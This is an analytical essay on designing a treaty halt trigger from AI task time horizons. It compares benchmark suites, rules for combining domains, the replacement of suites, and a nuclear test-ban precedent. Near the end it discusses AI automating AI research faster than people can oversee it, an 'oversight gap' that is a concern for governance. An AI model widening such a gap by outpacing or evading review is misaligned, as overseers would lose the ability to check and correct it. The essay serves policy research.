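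For research mathematics, the trigger could be an event, such as AI solving a set number of important problems from a list. Epoch AI already sorts its problems by how much a solution would matter, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough", a result that a typical mathematician would want to know about even outside their own field. A treaty could count only problems in one of the higher categories. The parties could include proofs as well as constructions by agreeing on the exact statements in Lean beforehand. In July Epoch AI still had reservations about Lean, partly because some problems are hard to express in it and software bugs could let a false proof through. The Riemann proof passed several independent checkers, which greatly reduces the risk from bugs. But if work guided by experts counted, a trigger that required one breakthrough would already have been met in 2026.

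Measuring laboratory planning and scientific judgment would require a pass rate based on expert marking. *LifeSciBench* uses this method across seven kinds of life-science work, with an expert-written marking guide for each task. The best model tested, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model. For physical experiments, inspectors could also count the rounds an AI needs to reach a result and compare that number with a human team's on the same equipment. Counting rounds rather than elapsed time would keep slow-growing cells from inflating the score, but the parties would have to run the experiments, and each test could take months.

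## Messier real-world work

Having experts mark answers is slow and expensive, so most designers of AI tests choose tasks that a program can score. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. A manager may ask for a better way to train new staff without saying what "better" means, and it may take months to find out whether the new way works. METR uses the term "messiness" for features like these unclear goals and slow feedback.

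Agents do worse on messy work than on tidy work, and how this gap changes over time matters a great deal for a treaty. If messy work trails tidy work by a fixed number of months, negotiators can allow for the delay when they choose a cutoff. But if the gap keeps widening, a time horizon measured on tidy tasks will become a worse guide to what AI can do in an ordinary job.

### Messiness within METR's own tasks

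Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 messiness factors, including whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. For example, fixing a bug on a live system is messier than fixing the same bug in a private copy of the program, because customers are using the live system and colleagues may be changing it at the same time.

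Among tasks that took people equally long, agents did much worse on the messier ones. In the failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues read, agents struggled most when they got no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group and followed each over time. Success rates rose about as fast in both groups, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This supports a fixed delay between progress on tidy tasks and progress on messy ones. If messiness halves an agent's odds of success at every task length, and the slope is 0.6, the agent's horizon is 2.2 times shorter on messy tasks than on tidy ones. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest update, the horizon on messy tasks reaches any given length about four months after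 the horizon on tidy tasks.

However, a program scored every task in the study, so even the messiest were tidy compared with running a project or dealing with a client. Kwa and colleagues say their results do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work AI would have to do to replace software engineers.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

Automatic scoring can miss some of what makes real-world work messy. A scoring program usually checks whether code does what the instructions ask. Project maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions. People's work can fall short of this standard too, as one contractor's fix to METR's own code did.

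Even a modest rejection rate would shorten a horizon considerably. Suppose maintainers reject one in five of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length. An agent must then pass the tests 62.5% of the time to have half its work accepted. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon becomes 1.8 times shorter than the measured one. It has no 80% horizon, because it would have to pass the tests every time to have 80% of its work accepted. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions, it would have no 50% horizon either.

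Automatic scoring can also be too harsh, as Qian found in computer-use benchmarks. A reviewer could correct scores that are too harsh or too lenient. For a fair comparison, the same reviewers would have to judge human and AI solutions without knowing which were which. If they rejected many of the human solutions too, the recorded human times would be too short, because some people would have stopped before their work was acceptable.

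Review would add a lot of work to each test. METR runs an agent six times on every task, or 1,368 attempts on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. If half of the attempts passed the automatic tests and a maintainer spent 30 minutes reviewing each of those, one model would need about 340 hours of review, or two months of full-time work for one person. An inspectorate could instead review a random sample and use the rejection rate to adjust the horizon.

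In paid freelance work, the client reviews the result. The 1,400 jobs in SWE-Lancer, which Kwa and colleagues cite, came from Upwork, where clients paid more than $1 million for them in total, or over $700 per job. Clients valued the results enough to pay for them, but price proved a poor guide to how difficult the jobs were for AI. A treaty body that wanted a time horizon for freelance work would therefore also need to know how many hours the freelancers worked.

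A treaty could also adopt METR's alternative, the share of the jobs' total pay that a model earns, and halt training when that share reaches, say, half. Citizens might find this easier to understand than a time horizon. But a few high-paying jobs could decide the result, and a model could earn half the total by doing many small jobs well without managing any large project.

### Tasks that call for judgment

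Reviewers matter even more when a task has no right answer to test for. METR's November 2026 update includes some tasks like this that are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. An AI researcher needs a similar skill to spot a weak argument before using a month of computing time on it. Models scored the arguments less well than humans did, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article on the update.

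Press accounts of the evaluation-design task contain two statements that are hard to reconcile. According to the same summary, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a separate summary of the article, repeats both statements. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to clear the bar without being one that METR would use. The first statement may also apply mainly to older models.

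A treaty would have to choose between the two standards. If it required a halt once AI-designed evaluations met METR's bar, Opus 5.5 would be a borderline case. If it required a halt only once a model designed an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, no model would be close to triggering it, assuming the harsher verdict applies to every model.

Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but nobody can say how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above", because expert ratings have no natural unit of time. A person could spend a day or a month designing an evaluation, and the extra weeks would probably make it better, so the task has no single length. METR could fix a length and compare the AI's design with what people produce in that time, as it does in RE-Bench, but it would need many human designs and several judges for each.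 Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

METR's assessments of individual models give a better idea of what poor judgment looks like. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A model that optimises the wrong measure can produce a useless result even if it does every later step correctly.

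METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with these tests. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had shared evidence that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. By September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, its main sources were background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests, such as Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. Governments that didn't trust one another would be unlikely to accept a verdict reached this way.

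Judgment may fall further behind because of how models are trained. Newsroom America reports that much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This works well when a computer can check each attempt, but it is harder to apply when success is ill defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. The similar growth rates in METR's 2025 study may therefore be weak evidence about judgment, because a computer could check every task in that study.

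### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

The tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents each day are a messier sample of work than any benchmark. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November.

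The November figures show how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them for two ranges of human time:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The lengths of these tasks are estimates, whereas METR times people doing its tasks. For the September report, OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take, and used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each one. The November ranges also rest on estimates of human effort. Fortune (2026) mistakenly reported that the September tasks took the agents four to eight hours, when those hours were estimates of human time.

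As an illustration, METR's curve can convert these percentages into growth in the time horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. The rise from 13% to 35% is 2.1 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. METR's benchmark figure of 3.6 months lies between the two. On this evidence, the agents improved about as fast on OpenAI's internal work as on METR's tidy tasks, though they started from a much lower level.

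The level of the horizon depends on whether successes with human help count. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Suppose exactly half did in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks unaided. Counting assisted successes too, they would have finished 70%. At a slope of 0.6, the horizon would be about 15 hours with assisted successes included and less than three hours without them. A task horizon normally means unaided work, but an intervention in an office does not always mean that the agent was failing. A researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted, or answered a question that an employee would also have asked.

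Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate. If both types of task took people equally long and the slope were 0.6, the horizon for monitoring would be 16 times that for serving code. Some of the difference in success may come from length, as training-run checks may be shorter tasks. But both types of work are part of the same research effort at the same company, so even under a treaty that specified "AI research tasks", the measured horizon could depend heavily on which tasks were chosen.

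### What the delegated tasks leave out

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They are likely to delegate work they expect an agent to complete, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder work, which lowers the success rate again and hides some of the progress. OpenAI reports that delegating higher-level and longer tasks became more common during 2026.

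The mix of work also changed. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also providing much more technical help and doing much more monitoring of runs. A change like this can raise the average success rate even if the agents do not improve. Suppose the only tasks were monitoring runs, with a 79% success rate, and writing serving code, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 47%. Sorting tasks by how long they take a human removes this effect only if the mix within each time range stays the same.

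Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The success rates therefore provide very little evidence about the work that calls for the most judgment, because researchers seldom delegate it to agents.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. These probably include many of the messiest tasks, since hard-to-check results are part of what makes work messy. If agents failed more often on them, the published success rates are too high. Some evidence does not depend on the classifier. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This suggests that agents have become useful for troubleshooting experiments, which is fairly messy work, but it does not show how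 long a problem they can solve.

Heavy users may also have a large influence on the results, since they run more sessions and may be better at choosing tasks and writing instructions. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune reports that a few people seem comfortable running many agents at once and that most use them sparingly. However, OpenAI's chart of success over time leaves out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so no point is based on only a handful of people.

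All of this would matter more under a treaty, because a company could influence the result without changing its models. To stay below a cutoff, it could encourage staff to give agents harder work or to step in sooner. Inspectors could prevent this by running each new model on a fixed sample of past tasks, but that sample would be another benchmark, and they would have to recreate the internal systems and data that each task relied on.

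### Naam's challenge to the benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) criticises the horizon charts themselves. He argues that benchmarks favour cut-and-dried tasks because a machine has to mark them, and that forecasters have mistaken the results for real-world ability. He used OpenAI's internal data from November and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to work out how long a task each company's agents could complete with 80% success. The horizons that benchmark trends would predict for the same models were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Those predicted by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long.

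Naam also compares each company's internal horizon with the horizon of the best models overall, which he extrapolates to 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. If the same-model comparison used the same internal horizons, benchmark trends predicted a little over six hours for each company. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

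Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's hours, and he acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. METR's November update, which allows a rough check, gives the best public models a 50% horizon of 27 hours, so Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% looks much too long. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, which would put the best models' 80% horizon between four and a half and seven hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was nearer ten, which would give less than three hours. On these figures the frontier is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's internal horizon, well short of 133. Naam's same-model ratio of 33 fits these figures better, although it lies at the top of the range.

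Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. If so, comparing the best model anywhere with the work of OpenAI's agents would exaggerate the gap. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they compare each company with its own models. Naam could not do the same for Anthropic, which he criticises for not publishing comparable data.

Some of the tasks people delegate may also be impossible. A researcher may ask for a file that no longer exists, or for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system. METR's suites contain few such tasks, since people have completed most of them. Naam lists this objection too, and it matters most at high success rates. The next table shows how far a given share of impossible tasks would shorten the measured horizon, with a slope of 0.6 on the rest:

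| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times shorter | 2.2 times shorter |
| 15% | 1.5 times shorter | 5 times shorter |
| 18% | 1.7 times shorter | 14 times shorter |
| 20% | 1.8 times shorter | No horizon |

If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about seven. But wrong instructions and missing files are part of real work, and a good employee would notice them and report back. Whoever designs the test decides whether reporting back counts as success.

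Naam's choice of 80% makes the gap look larger in another way. OpenAI's two ranges of human time are exactly one doubling apart, so they give a rough slope for each month. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the curve through the two March figures has a slope of 0.69 and the curve through the October figures has a slope of 0.46:

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
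|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This rough calculation gives a result close to Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI, and it shows how he could find very slow growth in data that also contain fast growth. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's internal figure, which amounts to a delay of about 13 months at METR's doubling rate.

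The 80% figures are also fragile, because they come from extending a curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two ranges. If agents had finished 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the slope would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than double the actual estimate, even though the agents had done worse on long tasks. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would give a much firmer estimate.

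Differences between horizons this short may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks on METR's suite that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, an agent with a 12-minute horizon is almost as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon. Compared with a 30-minute horizon, the benchmark prediction for OpenAI is about 13 times too long.

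Naam still has a strong case that reliability matters. A company that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs a success rate well above 50%, and agents that fail a fifth of their 15-minute tasks will need supervision. If a treaty is meant to stop AI from running a research programme without people, slow growth in the 80% time horizon would be reassuring. It would be less reassuring if the parties feared a system that could make many attempts and keep the best, because a 50% success rate could then be enough.

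Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with messiness. METR's hours are how long tasks take outside contractors, whereas OpenAI's report refers only to the time "a human" would take. Contractors in METR's data took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect researchers who know the company's code, a similar difference could explain the whole twelvefold gap at 50%. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could test this by timing outside contractors on a sample of the delegated tasks, although the contractors would first have to learn the company's systems.

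## One cutoff under different task suites

A drafter who knows the best current horizon and its growth rate can estimate when a cutoff would take effect. Suppose the horizon is h hours today and doubles every D months. After T months it will be h × 2^(T/D) hours. Setting this equal to the cutoff, H, and solving for T gives the crossing time:

T = D · log2(H/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and D converts it into months.

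Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models on METR's software tasks at up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour cutoff is 0.57 of a doubling away, so models would cross it in about two months, in late January 2027. On another suite, horizons might be 50 times shorter, as METR found for computer use in 2025, but grow at the same rate. The best horizon would then be 32 minutes and the cutoff 6.2 doublings away, so the halt would come after 22 months, around the start of October 2028.

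These dates, like all dates from this formula, are illustrations that assume present growth continues. *The Horizon Gap* reports doubling trends as measurements and does not treat them as a law.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) also published crossing dates in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it. They fitted a line to the TH1.1 horizons of leading models released since 2023, which doubled every 129 days. That line reaches 40 hours around December 2026, while a line through all models since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. Starting from the latest model instead of the fitted line would give a date earlier than December 2026. That model, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours, which would grow to 40 hours in about five months at 129 days per doubling. A treaty that acted on forecasts would have to specify which models go into the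 trend and where the projection starts.

Malo and colleagues also tested how well an older trend predicted later results by fitting a line to models released before February 2025 and comparing it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight beat the prediction, with a median horizon 3.6 times as long as expected. That is almost two doublings, so a government that had planned its halt around the older trend would have had far less time than it thought.

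### How a harder suite delays the halt

If horizons on one suite are k times shorter than on another, h becomes h/k and the formula becomes:

T = D · log2(H/h) + D · log2(k)

The second term is the delay between the two halts. When both suites have the same doubling time, the delay depends only on that doubling time and on k, so changing the cutoff moves both halts by the same amount. The next table uses a 40-hour cutoff and a doubling time of 3.6 months throughout.

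| Tasks | Best horizon | Times shorter than 27 hours | Time to 40 hours | Delay behind software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 27 hours | 1 | 2 months | None |
| Screen tasks, if the newest models have reached 3 hours | 3 hours | 9 | 13 months | 11 months |
| Research tasks delegated by OpenAI's staff | 2.2 hours | 12 | 15 months | 13 months |
| Screen tasks at a 50-fold gap | 32 minutes | 50 | 22 months | 20 months |

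The three-hour figure is a guess, because the newest models' published scores on long screen tasks include partial credit. The 50-fold gap is probably out of date, but it is the most recent one based on METR's own estimates for computer use.

A government that feared long screen tasks more than long software tasks could treat the delay as advance notice. At a 50-fold gap, models with a 40-hour software horizon can do screen tasks of 48 minutes, and the government would have 20 months' notice before the screen horizon also reached 40 hours. If the gap has narrowed to nine-fold, it would have 11 months. A treaty that measured only screen tasks would respond late to progress in software. By the time the screen horizon reached 40 hours, the software horizon at a 50-fold gap would be 2,000 hours, which Malo and colleagues count as a working year.

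When two domains grow at different rates, each doubling of the cutoff lengthens the delay between them by the difference in their doubling times. The success rates for OpenAI's delegated tasks imply that their 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. At that rate, the horizon would take 21 months to reach 40 hours, not 15, and an 80-hour cutoff would add another five months, compared with 3.6 for METR's tasks. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, so each doubling of the cutoff would widen the gap between driving and software by more than 16 months.

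An error in the doubling time matters most when a suite's horizon is far below the cutoff. If the true doubling time were five months instead of 3.6, the software suite would reach the 40-hour cutoff less than a month later than predicted, but a suite with a 32-minute horizon would reach it almost nine months later than predicted.

At 80% success, the calculation can become unusable. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks barely rose between March and October, which implies a doubling time of about a year and a half and puts a 40-hour cutoff some 11 years away. If agents had done slightly worse on the longer tasks in October, the curve would have been steeper and implied a crossing in less than two and a half years, so a treaty should not rely on either date. Naam's gaps at 80% success, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, would mean delays of 18 and 19 months if they stayed constant,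 though he finds that the gap is widening.

Measurement errors can also move the date of the halt, as harder suites do. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human times would move it by 3.6 × log2(2.3), or about four months, in either direction. The confidence interval for a single model can make a much larger difference. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so when METR tested the model, a 40-hour cutoff could have been ten and a half months away or already passed.

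The faster time horizons grow, the less calendar time these errors amount to. A tenfold error amounted to almost two years of growth when horizons doubled every seven months, and amounts to one year now. But faster growth also leaves governments less time to notice and correct errors.

### Rules for several domains

A treaty that measured several domains would need a rule for combining them. Suppose it covers software, with a 27-hour horizon, and screen tasks, with a 32-minute horizon, and that both horizons double every 3.6 months.

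| Rule | Halt after | Software horizon at the halt | Screen horizon at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either domain reaches 40 hours | 2 months | 40 hours | 48 minutes |
| Software reaches 40 hours and screen tasks reach 4 | 10 months | 200 hours | 4 hours |
| One pooled suite reaches 40 hours | 12 months | 283 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Both domains reach 40 hours | 22 months | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |

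One compromise is to pool all the tasks into one suite and fit one curve, but the model may not have a 50% chance of success on either kind of task at the pooled horizon. Suppose half the tasks come from each domain, with the same slope and the same spread of lengths. The pooled horizon is then the geometric mean of the two domains' horizons, about 3.8 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the model succeeds on 84% of software tasks of that length and 16% of screen tasks, which average to 50%.

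The pooled curve is also flatter than either of the curves it combines. Its slope around 3.8 hours is about 0.32, not far above the 0.25 that METR treats as the minimum for a meaningful horizon. The pooled 80% horizon is 18 minutes, compared with more than five hours for software alone. Zhao notes that demographers have known about this kind of distortion since the 1970s. In a population that mixes frail and robust people, the frail die sooner, so the death rate of those who remain can fall even if no individual's risk does.

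The mix of tasks matters as much as the cutoff. Average success would cross 50% at about 13 hours if three-quarters of the pooled tasks were software, and at about one hour if only a quarter were. The difference amounts to 13 months. Negotiators could argue over those shares for a long time, because there is no natural proportion of software tasks to screen tasks.

Pooling can also hide a domain that has stopped improving. If screen tasks stayed at 32 minutes while software kept improving at its present pace, the pooled horizon would double only every 7.2 months. It would reach 40 hours after about two years, by which time the software horizon would be almost 3,000 hours.

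Halting when any one domain crosses the cutoff avoids this, because weak performance in one domain cannot delay a halt triggered by another. Adding a domain can only bring the halt forward, so the list needs careful limits. If it included chess, the halt might have begun decades ago. Each added domain also raises the chance of a mistaken halt. Suppose the treaty tests five domains, and a model that is below the cutoff in all of them has a 10% chance of scoring above it in each. If the errors are independent, the model has a 41% chance of triggering a mistaken halt. The parties could require a second test before halting, which would take a few weeks.

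Requiring all domains to cross the cutoff makes missed halts more likely instead. A model that is above the cutoff in all five domains, with a 90% chance of showing it in each, would escape the halt 41% of the time. The halt would also have to wait for the slowest domain. Self-driving cars can drive for 42 minutes with an even chance of needing no help, and that horizon doubles every 20 months. Including driving would postpone a 40-hour halt by almost ten years. Even without driving, the wait could be long, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range is ten doublings, or three years at the current software rate. METR also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that its benchmarks mostly leave out. In practice, "all domains"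 would therefore mean all the domains that had been tested.

A majority rule would reduce both problems. A treaty could use three suites (METR's software tasks, OpenAI's delegated research, and screen tasks at the 50-fold gap) and require a halt once the time horizon reached 40 hours on two of them. That halt would come after about 15 months. One faulty test could not cause or prevent it if the other two gave the same result.

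Separate cutoffs give drafters the most control. They could set 40 hours for software and 48 minutes for screen tasks, which the models in this example would reach on the same day. But a screen-task cutoff chosen only to match the software date would require a second measurement without addressing another concern. It makes more sense to base each cutoff on what an AI could do if it succeeded at tasks of that length, and that choice depends on which kind of task tracks the danger. The treaty would still have to specify whether crossing one cutoff is enough to trigger a halt. It would also need timed human attempts in every domain, which few existing benchmarks have.

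Of these rules, the any-domain rule with separate cutoffs seems the easiest to defend. It keeps each measurement visible, and a government that thinks one domain is treated too strictly can dispute that domain's cutoff alone. Pooling is the hardest to defend, because very different models could have the same pooled time horizon of 40 hours.

### Replacing a suite without moving the cutoff by accident

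Whichever rule the parties choose, they will have to replace their task suites. METR warns on its results page that TH1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, so the parties could not have enforced a 40-hour cutoff on that suite. A replacement has to contain tasks much longer than the cutoff, and the parties have to switch to it without accidentally changing when they halt.

Everything that affects the score should stay frozen between replacements, including the tasks, their human times, their pass marks and the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but changed earlier models' horizons less. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20% cut delays a halt by more than a month. The parties might still want to correct a plain mistake, but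 they should have to restate the cutoff at the same time.

The agent's software needs freezing too. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it could send several commands at once and 13.9% when it had to send them one at a time. With a slope of 0.6, that difference makes the same model's horizon on the same tasks about 1.4 times as long, which is equivalent to two months of progress. The benchmark labels the version used for its results by date, v2026.06.24, and a treaty could identify its suites in the same way. An old setup may hold back a new model, so inspectors could also run the best current setup, provided that the treaty specifies which result counts.

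To connect an old suite to a new one, inspectors would run the same models on both. METR's page shows results from both TH1, which cover models up to November 2025, and TH1.1, so readers can see how much each model's result changed. Inspectors would need to run both suites before the old one saturates. The leading agents in *OSWorld 2.0* scored between 79% and 83% on the first OSWorld, but their best scores on the new tasks ranged from 13.0% to 20.6%. At a slope of 0.6, the new scores span almost one doubling of the horizon, and the old ones span less than half a doubling. A conversion based on the old scores would have understated the differences between these models.

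The treaty body could then restate the cutoff. If every overlap model had a horizon r times shorter on the new suite, the new cutoff would be H/r. For example, extrapolating Claude Opus 4.6's February result on TH1.1 gives about 68 hours for November, whereas TH2 gave 27 hours. If the difference came entirely from harder tasks, r would be 2.5, and a 40-hour cutoff on TH1.1 would become 16 hours on TH2, which the best public models would already have passed. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of its interval, r would be about 1.1 and the new cutoff 36 hours, which those models have not reached. Keeping the cutoff at 40 hours on TH2 would have postponed the halt by almost five months in the first case and by about two weeks in the second.

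A single ratio may not be enough to convert a cutoff between suites, because a new suite can shorten strong models' horizons by a larger factor than weak ones'. Suppose one model's horizon is four hours on the old suite and two on the new, and a stronger model's is 16 hours on the old and six on the new. A straight line through these points on logarithmic scales converts a 40-hour cutoff to about 12 hours, while the stronger model's ratio alone gives 15. Both figures are extrapolations, because 40 hours is beyond the old suite's reliable range. It would be better to choose a first cutoff that the first suite can measure, and to have the next suite ready before models reach that cutoff.

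The parties should agree on the conversion formula and the overlap models before anyone can see whose companies each choice would spare. The treaty also needs a default for when they cannot agree. The formula could apply automatically after a fixed period, and the parties could overrule it by vote.

### The nuclear test limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 faced a similar problem. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded far away. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried those waves better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Estimates based on Nevada tests made some Soviet tests appear to break the limit, and the US government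 accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

In 1988, each country set off an explosion at its own site and let the other's scientists measure it with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. Seismographs recorded the same two explosions, so both governments could compare the methods. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests and left the 150-kiloton limit unchanged.

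The joint experiment served the same purpose as an overlap between task suites would, and it worked partly because both sides ran it together. But a kiloton is a physical quantity that stays the same however anyone measures it. An hour of human work on one suite may be harder for AI than an hour on another, so a horizon treaty could not simply keep the same cutoff when its suite changed.

It could not take as long either. Almost 21 months passed between the second explosion and the new protocol. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow more than fiftyfold in that time. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test. A halt agreement would need its conversion formula in the original text, and people would have to start timing the tasks for the second suite before the first suite came into use.

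## Which kind of task tracks the danger

A formula can convert a cutoff from one task suite to another, but which kind of task the treaty should measure depends on what the parties want the halt to prevent. People who fear that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can oversee have reason to measure performance on AI research tasks. Others would measure general competence, skills that could be used to cause direct harm, or whichever skill AI masters last.

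### AI research tasks

Almost any danger from AI arrives sooner if AI systems speed up the work of building better ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and most described it as amplifying the other risks.

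Automation could also produce research faster than people can check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers would produce more code and experiments to review, while a company with fewer human researchers would have fewer people able to spot mistakes. Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help with the reviewing. But safety is harder to measure than ability, so safety research may be harder to speed up.

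The best evidence that AI already accelerates AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

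The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

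Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models' scores could fit a steady rate of progress with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. Inspectors would therefore need access to those unreleased models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use.

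If overall progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, though she took no part in METR's assessment. AI ability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, and x the factor by which they must speed up to double the total. Then:

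s·x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

If s is between a half and two-thirds, x is between 2.5 and 3, the range Cotra considers reasonable. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so researchers must become x² times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes x to be between 2 and 3, which means researchers must become 4 to 9 times as productive. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

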